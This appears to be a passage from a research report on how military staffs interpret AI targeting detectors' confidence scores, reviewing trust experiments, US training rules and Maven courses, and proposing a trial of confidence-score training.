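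A measure based on participants' brain activity before they answered reached 68 percent on the trials with wrong cues. This result is scientifically interesting, but few watch officers will wear the sensors. A simpler remedy would be to have some team members judge the object before they see the AI's answer.

A follow-up study, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), supports that idea. It compared a fast, less accurate AI with a slow, more accurate one. The 17 participants were right 50 percent of the time when the fast AI was wrong and 61 percent of the time when the slow AI was wrong. For simulated teams of eight, the figures were 74 and 100 percent. Baker and colleagues conclude that the delay gave people time to form their own impression, so fewer of them made the same mistake. The slow AI was also more accurate, but that should have made people follow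 it more readily.

The perfect score should be treated with caution, though. A simple majority vote among eight independent people, each right 61 percent of the time, would be right only about 73 percent of the time. The teams weighted each answer by the time it took, so either response times carried a lot of information or this small group was unusual. A headquarters shouldn't expect eight officers to correct every delayed mistake.

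### What a summary removes

Officers between the operator and the commander condense what they hear. Suppose three independent teams each report that a vehicle is "likely" to be a launcher, which in American usage means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If launchers and other vehicles are equally common, three reports of 55 percent combine to 65 percent, and three of 80 percent combine to 98 percent. The commander hears "likely" three times in both cases, but only the second combination would pass a strike threshold of 95 percent.

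Averaging analysts' estimates can also hide disagreement. The average is 70 percent whether four analysts all say 70 or two say 95 and two say 45. In the split group, someone may have seen something the others missed, and the commander should ask what it was before ordering more aerial reconnaissance. If the summary begins "the staff assesses" and gives only the average, the commander won't know there was a disagreement to ask about.

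Cautious officers can do damage too. If an operator reports a well-tested 97 percent confidence that an object is a launcher, and two superiors each subtract ten points to be safe, the commander hears 77 percent and may let a real launcher go. Neither superior has new evidence, and both have adjusted for doubt that the original figure already included.

A report could avoid most of this loss by giving, in one line, the original probability, the number of independent sources, any dissent and whether the analysts had seen the AI's score first. For example, from "80 percent launcher, one image, three analysts, all saw the AI's score," a commander can see that the analysts' views should not count as three independent opinions. This suggested format is based on the arithmetic, not on a trial. Because a longer report takes more time, a staff might reserve it for targets near a decision threshold.

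### Whether distrust spreads

One member's distrust could affect a whole staff. *As Confidence Aligns* reviews research in which people who made decisions together became more alike in confidence. The same happened to people who decided separately but could see each other's decisions and confidence levels, and the effect could last into later tasks done alone. These studies make it plausible that distrust of a machine spreads the same way, but they don't show it, because they concern people's confidence in their own judgments. The drone experiments can't settle the question because their teams never met.

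An operator's distrust of a detector could also spread through selective reporting, even if the operator never tries to persuade anyone. The operator may discard the detector's alerts and mention only its failures. Colleagues higher in the chain of command would then hear about a fuel truck misidentified as a launcher, but not about the launchers the detector found. Their lower opinion of the detector would be reasonable given the biased sample they had heard. A unit can guard against this by circulating the detector's full record, including the correct alerts that operators rejected.

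Coalition partners may start with different levels of trust in AI. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. They warn that similar differences between allies could hamper joint operations. But national figures are a weak guide to any one officer's behaviour. Another study they cite found that Americans were the most positive about robots of the groups it compared.

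### How little has been tested in headquarters

Most of this evidence comes from civilians working alone for less than an hour on tasks with quick, certain answers. The face-matching and colour experiments recruited people online, and the drone teams were computer simulations. None of these participants knew the others, answered to a superior or expected consequences for being wrong. A real staff has all these pressures. It also has advantages that the experiments removed, such as experience, other sources and time to argue.

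Published military research has not filled the gap. In 2021, Konaev and colleagues found that few US military programmes on AI or autonomy directly studied trust in human-machine teams, and called for experiments under operational conditions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the US Army's research laboratory, cites an earlier review of 76 studies on people working with autonomous systems. Most of those studies took place in laboratories and had limited real-world applicability. Armed forces may have run better trials since then without publishing them.

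Some proposals have no human data. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates an operator and an AI jointly assessing whether a strike on an air-defence network would be proportionate. Its equations link trust, workload, shared awareness and the AI's authority. In the simulation, trust collapses under high uncertainty faster than the controls can reduce the AI's authority. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and the strength of each link, so this result is a hypothesis worth testing about how a staff might fail.

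An ordinary command-post exercise could test many of these ideas. The controllers know the true answers, and the software can log each operator's judgment before and after the AI's score appears. Observers would need to record the probability each officer passes on and what the commander finally hears. Half of the cells could see the AI's score immediately and half only after making a first judgment, with the same targets and time limits. The records would show whether operators followed the AI when they should have, which officers left out the uncertainty, and whether making a first judgment was worth the delay.

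## What armed forces require and teach, and what is known of the results

Armed forces have put AI command systems into service without waiting for trials like these. Several official texts call on forces to train users, mostly so that they understand the systems' "capabilities and limitations". Each force can decide whether this training includes how to read a confidence figure.

### What the rules require

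The United States has published the most detailed requirements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in what a weapon can do and in the doctrine and tactics for using it. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to defeat it. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it.

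None of these clauses mentions probability, uncertainty or confidence scores. The directive uses the word "confidence" to mean the department's assurance that a weapon will work as intended. A service could reasonably treat a detector's error rate in snow as a limitation and teach it, but it could also satisfy the wording with a slide that reads "performance may degrade in bad weather". An operator who has seen only the slide would know to be careful, but not whether detections scored 0.95 in snow are correct 90 percent of the time or 50 percent.

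The directive comes closest to addressing distribution shift in a clause that requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings or input data that could make the weapon fail. The clause does not specify how the findings should reach the operator.

It is also unclear how far the directive applies to command systems, because it covers only weapon systems. It clearly covers software inside an air-defence battery that picks out targets for the crew. Maven is harder to classify, because it sends targets from a headquarters to separate guns and aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system and changing doctrine and training to match. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the directive's training clauses would apply to Maven's operators. Otherwise, they have the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which call even more loosely for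 "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of its AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review of it every year. Anyone designing a course around the 2023 text should first check for a newer version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes the 2023 training clause together with one requiring displays to be "readily understandable to trained operators". Because that standard applies to trained operators, a service can't count on the display to make up for inadequate training.

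The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days, again covering AI's "capabilities, limitations, and implications". A separate clause on standard methods for testing AI may help people who have to interpret confidence scores more than the curriculum does, because an instructor can't teach what a score of 0.95 means until someone has measured how often outputs with that score are correct.

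A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the duty harder to drop, but the phrase doesn't specify what an operator must know to exercise that judgment.

The main international text is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding and which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under the declaration, as quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, states should train personnel who "use or approve the use" of military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is broader than the American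 directive because it covers military AI in general, and so command systems as well as weapons.

The declaration's training clause mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. A May 2025 draft UN text on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias. A force that trained people only to resist bad advice might produce operators like trainee B in the 40-contact exercise, who wasted checks while the detector was working well and had none left when it was working poorly.

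British and NATO policies use similar language about responsibility. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from the November 2024 version of the British defence publication JSP 936. It also quotes "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024. Neither phrase concerns training or uncertainty, though the full documents may cover both.

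NDTV reports that the newest public edition of the American targeting doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the April 2026 edition explains how to handle a confidence score.

Military AI projects don't always follow the rules that exist. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it went into use. If nobody monitors a detector in the field, instructors will have no local accuracy figures to teach from. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

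### What the courses cover

The US Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence has assembled a standard set of Maven courses. DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, reports that the center's instructors spent the first week of June in Puerto Rico with a support unit that was about to deploy and had no immediate access to Maven. Twelve soldiers took the operator and builder courses, and the unit began an exercise the next day. The Army has also made a manual with 70 tutorial videos and a chatbot that answers questions about procedures.

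| Course | Length | Contents that public accounts list |
|---|---|---|
| Maven overview for senior leaders | 2 hours | None (the course is classified) |
| Maven basic operator | 6 hours | Maps and layers of data |
| Maven basic builder | 40 hours | Importing, reshaping and displaying data; building applications |
| Maven advanced builder, in development in June 2026 | 10 days | Automated data pipelines, custom data structures, applications that use AI tools |
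| Staff-college AI elective | 48 hours | How language models work; building AI agents |

These accounts are short news articles, so although they don't mention probability or confidence scores, an instructor may well cover them. The classified course could also include Maven's measured accuracy. The minimum syllabus for reading probabilities takes about half a day, so it would not fit into the two-hour overview and would take up most of the six-hour operator course. Senior leaders, who approve the standards for what counts as a target, get the shortest course, though many will have studied statistics or intelligence work elsewhere.

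The builder course may matter more for confidence figures than its title suggests. An earlier DVIDS article (2026) describes a trial run in May for instructors from 11 Army training centres. They learned to import, transform and display data in Maven, and worked on problems from their own units. One wanted to automate the drafting of operations orders. A data scientist who helped develop the course expected its graduates to build applications and AI agents for their commanders.

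A soldier who builds a dashboard of detections could choose whether it shows confidence scores, whether 0.81 and 0.97 both appear as "high", and where to set the cutoff. These choices affect everyone who uses the dashboard, so an hour on confidence scores might do more good in the builder course than in the operator course, provided that builders have access to the scores.

The elective at the US Army Command and General Staff College goes deeper into how the models work. According to EIN Presswire's *Beyond the basic rifleman*, 130 students took it in its first year, and nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in operations. They learned what tokens are and how models take in data, then built AI agents for problems in their own fields. The instructors plan to move some of the early lessons into the college's core course.

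On the first day of the elective, the instructors asked how many students knew how their rifle works. Soldiers learn the mechanism so that they can clear a malfunction, and the elective applies the same idea to AI. The comparison is a good way to interest officers, but a language model's errors are harder to notice than a jammed rifle because the model usually answers as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Knowing what a token is can help an officer understand why a token probability measures wording more than truth, but identifying a wrong answer requires a second source or a record of past errors.

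West Point spreads its AI teaching over several years. All cadets learn to work with AI tools, whatever their main subject, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–25. It wants cadets to reach "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations of a system match its accuracy. This is close to trust calibration, and of the aims these programmes state, it comes nearest to reading AI reliability correctly. The US Naval Academy announced a new school in October 2026 that will cover AI, information warfare and robotics (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026). The announcement and the Pentagon office that supports Maven both use the phrase "super intelligence", so anyone looking for newer courses may have to search for that term as well as "AI".

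Courses in other countries are much harder to find in public sources, though other forces may teach the subject without publicising it. Foreign officers attend the American elective, including a Zambian lieutenant colonel who built an assistant for questions about doctrine. The Canadian military intelligence trainees in Mandel's experiment learned to reason with counts, but their lesson covered probability in general, not AI.

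### West Point cadets and the public

None of these articles reports a test of whether the courses improve judgment. The closest available evidence is the West Point study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, in which Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared cadets with civilians of similar age and education.

In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations to take part, and 236 did, for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and consisted of the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

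Participants did five practice rounds of identifying aircraft, with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most test rounds, an AI or human adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the adviser was right and whether to describe it as well tested or "still undergoing testing".

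The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, and only advice from the AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, only where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
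| Counted as rejecting the AI's right advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the advice was right in about half of the trials they count. The adjusted figures leave those trials out and are the better ones to quote. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

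The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably far too high. The study defines following advice as switching to it, and the counts suggest that people who had already answered correctly, and kept their answer when the AI agreed, were recorded as rejecting the AI's advice.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the AI's advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, it was right in 258. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those trials and disagreed in about 59. The study counts 229 rejections, so only about 30 came from real disagreements. The same calculation for the public gives 304 rejections in 382 disagreements.

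On that estimate, when cadets disagreed with correct advice, they rejected it about half of the time, while the public did so about 80 percent of the time. The study reports no difference in algorithm aversion between the groups, but the cadets may have been less averse. The real percentages could be quite different because the test rounds were harder than practice. Someone with the original data could settle the question quickly.

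### How cadets responded to claims about testing

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). The public changed theirs nearly as often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). These figures combine AI and human advisers, and cadets responded similarly to both. The study doesn't explain why its summary table gives higher overall rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the cadets' rate is well below the public's in both sets of figures.

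The experiment shows that cadets pay attention to claims about testing. The researchers interpret this as a sign of calibrated trust, but the experiment can't quite show that, because a "well tested" adviser was no more likely to be right than the other kind, so cadets gained nothing by listening to it more. Their attention to such claims is encouraging for the idea of putting a note about test results beside a detector's score, but it also means that an unfounded claim from a vendor could sway them.

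The result also does not show that cadets can interpret a confidence score, since they never saw one. Someone who sensibly prefers a tested system to an untested one may still not know how to respond differently to scores of 0.60 and 0.90.

Cadets were more likely than the public to agree that AI has many beneficial uses, but less likely to agree that it is on balance more accurate than people. Net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, was 87.7 for cadets and 72.5 for the public on the first statement, and −6.9 for cadets and 26.6 for the public on the second. A cadet can therefore be enthusiastic about AI and still doubt any particular answer, which seems a healthy attitude for an operator.

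### Did training make the difference?

The researchers didn't assign anyone to a training programme, so the study can't show that training caused the cadets' better results. West Point selects its students, and all of them expect to use military technology in their careers. They also get basic military training that has nothing to do with AI. The public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology. Their argument is fair for the task itself, but weaker for people's readiness to believe a machine.

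The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. The public scored 52 percent on a task with two possible answers, which is about what they would have scored by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that researchers describe as extensively tested. The cadets could do the task reasonably well, so they had more reason to keep their own answers.

The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, and knowledge and opinions of AI. This counts against the simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out, because five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. A person who guesses will get four or five of them right 19 percent of the time.

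The same analysis gives little support to the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. If it had, people who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often, but background in AI didn't significantly predict this. Some other part of a military education may have helped, such as practice in making decisions under pressure. The researchers acknowledge that they can't identify the cause, although their conclusion suggests that training can reduce such biases.

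Press coverage was less careful. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) makes a claim about training that the study did not test. The article also describes the mistake as trusting a chatbot, but the AI only labelled an aircraft friendly or hostile. It refers to the tool's "own confidence indicators", but those were the researchers' descriptions of testing. It reports that 87.7 percent of cadets saw beneficial uses for AI, but that figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

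Horowitz was more cautious in the same article, saying that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets' preparation is probably not typical of the military today. The study recommends repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Those groups include many of the people who now use Maven.

The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when an AI fails to flag a target, a common kind of error, because people could revise their answers only after receiving advice. In the Berlin experiments on a spacecraft life-support system, practice with one kind of failure did little to protect people against another. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is therefore no assurance that they would notice a launcher the AI had failed to flag.

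### When a little knowledge is worse than none

In a 2024 article, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn analysed the responses of all 9,000 adults in the 2022 survey. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. This pattern should worry anyone who designs a short course. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

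A six-hour course could conceivably move a soldier from healthy suspicion to the part of that curve where people overtrust AI most. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew, not the effect of teaching them. People who already liked technology may have both read about AI and trusted it more. Few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

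The finding is therefore a reason to test short courses rather than cancel them, and to prefer courses that show the software failing over those that cover only its features. Someone who has spent six hours learning to put detections on a map, but has never seen a wrong one, has the kind of partial familiarity that the survey associates with over-reliance.

### What soldiers should be able to do without AI

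If the cadets did better because they could recognise the aircraft themselves, armed forces should protect that kind of skill. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which tasks to share with them, and which tasks soldiers must still be able to do alone. They would then train and assess people accordingly.

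Analysts in an imagery cell, for example, might have to tell a launcher from a fuel truck to a set standard without the detector, and retake the test every six months. An operator can improve on a more accurate AI only by choosing well when the two disagree, and an operator who can't recognise a launcher has no basis for choosing.

Teaching officers with AI could weaken those skills or prevent them from forming. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, borrow three terms from medicine for this danger. "Never-skilling" means failing to learn a skill because a machine always did the work, "mis-skilling" means learning the machine's mistakes, and "deskilling" means losing a skill one had. They propose using AI in the classroom in ways that make students think. Their evidence comes mostly from universities and hospitals. Mis-skilling is perhaps the most relevant to imagery work, because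 a trainee who learns to recognise launchers from a detector's labels will also learn to see launchers where the detector has wrongly labelled them.

Training in recognising vehicles unaided competes for time with training in probabilities, and nobody has measured which helps an operator more. An operator who is already good at recognising launchers probably gains more from learning about base rates, but one who is close to guessing should learn the vehicles first.

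### A technical translator in each unit

A force could put a technical "translator" in each headquarters instead of training every operator to interpret a model's test results. This person would understand both the software's tests and the unit's work, and would explain each to the people who specialize in the other. The unit in Puerto Rico has taken a step in this direction by choosing an information systems engineering officer to lead the soldiers who work with its data. That officer's listed duties are running the dashboard and the shared map, while a translator would also have to know how the models fail.

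The strongest argument for translators is that many of the tasks involved in interpreting confidence scores need doing only once per unit, not once per operator. Someone has to tally confirmed detections at each score, recalculate the proportion of correct alerts when the unit moves, and find out what changed when a vendor replaces the model. Few watch officers have the time or statistical knowledge to do this. A commander setting a threshold could also ask the translator how often the system has been right in this region, which no screen shows.

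A translator can't help with individual detections, though. If a cell makes 1,000 decisions an hour, one translator would have 3.6 seconds for each. Operators would still need to recognise an odd case and know when to call for help. A headquarters that works around the clock would need at least two translators. Operators may also rely on the translator to question detections as well as to handle the statistics, and accept a detection because "the data officer checked the model".

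Staffing is a practical obstacle to placing a specialist in every brigade. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon division that helps manage education on responsible AI had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. As of February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The 130 graduates of the staff-college elective could do part of the specialists' job, since their instructors already expect them to spread what they learned. However, the course prepared them to build agents, while a specialist's main task is to find out how often a model is wrong.

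Translators are probably worth adding where a force can find them, but not as a substitute for teaching operators. No trial has compared headquarters with and without translators.

### A trial that would settle the question

The Army could find out whether training works at fairly low cost, because its training centres teach Maven from one standard curriculum. It could randomly assign whole classes to one of two groups, both of which would take the six-hour operator course. One group would then spend two more hours on ordinary Maven practice. The other would spend those two hours learning about confidence figures, with a few counting problems and a short exercise that includes high-confidence errors.

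Both groups need the same extra time, because two more hours with any software might improve performance. Assigning whole classes rather than individuals makes it less likely that trainees will pass the lesson on to the comparison group.

About eight weeks later, at their own units, all the trainees would judge the same 40 detections under a time limit, 30 known to be right and 10 known to be wrong. They would record a first answer before seeing the score. Whoever runs the test should not know which course each person took.

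About 360 trainees could be enough for the trial. Suppose that people from the ordinary course accept 40 percent of the wrong detections and the Army wants to be able to find a drop to 30 percent. If every decision were independent, about 350 decisions on wrong detections in each group would give an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that size. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, and so, to a lesser extent, do those of classmates. If the correlations are 0.2 within a person and 0.02 between classmates, which are plausible guesses, each group needs five times as many decisions. That comes to 15 classes of 12 in each group, so each of the 11 training centres would have to run about three of the 30 classes.

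The result has to cover correct detections as well as wrong ones. The table shows invented results for the ordinary course and two possible outcomes for the new lesson.

| | Right detections accepted | Wrong detections accepted | Right decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary course | 90% | 40% | 33 |
| New lesson makes people more cautious | 80% | 30% | 31 |
| New lesson improves their judgment | 90% | 30% | 34 |

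Trainees accept fewer wrong detections in both outcomes, so reporting only that figure would make the training look successful in either case. In the first outcome, they also reject more correct detections and make more mistakes overall. A commander who fears wrongful strikes far more than misses might still welcome that change, but could get much the same effect without training by raising the threshold.

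Commanders need a different test. Each could receive a list of 100 nominated targets with their scores and a short description of how the detector was tested, then estimate how many nominations are wrong and decide which to send back for another look. Half of the lists would come from conditions the description doesn't cover. A commander who has learned from the training should notice the mismatch and ask for local test figures before approving any targets.

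West Point could run a smaller version even sooner. Its compulsory course had 529 cadets on the invitation list in 2025. The academy could teach half of the class groups about confidence scores before the aircraft task and the rest afterwards, so that nobody misses the lesson. The AI would display a confidence score instead of a sentence about its testing, and the score would be informative in some rounds and misleading in others. Both halves would have had the same selection and military training, so a difference between them would come from the lesson or from chance.
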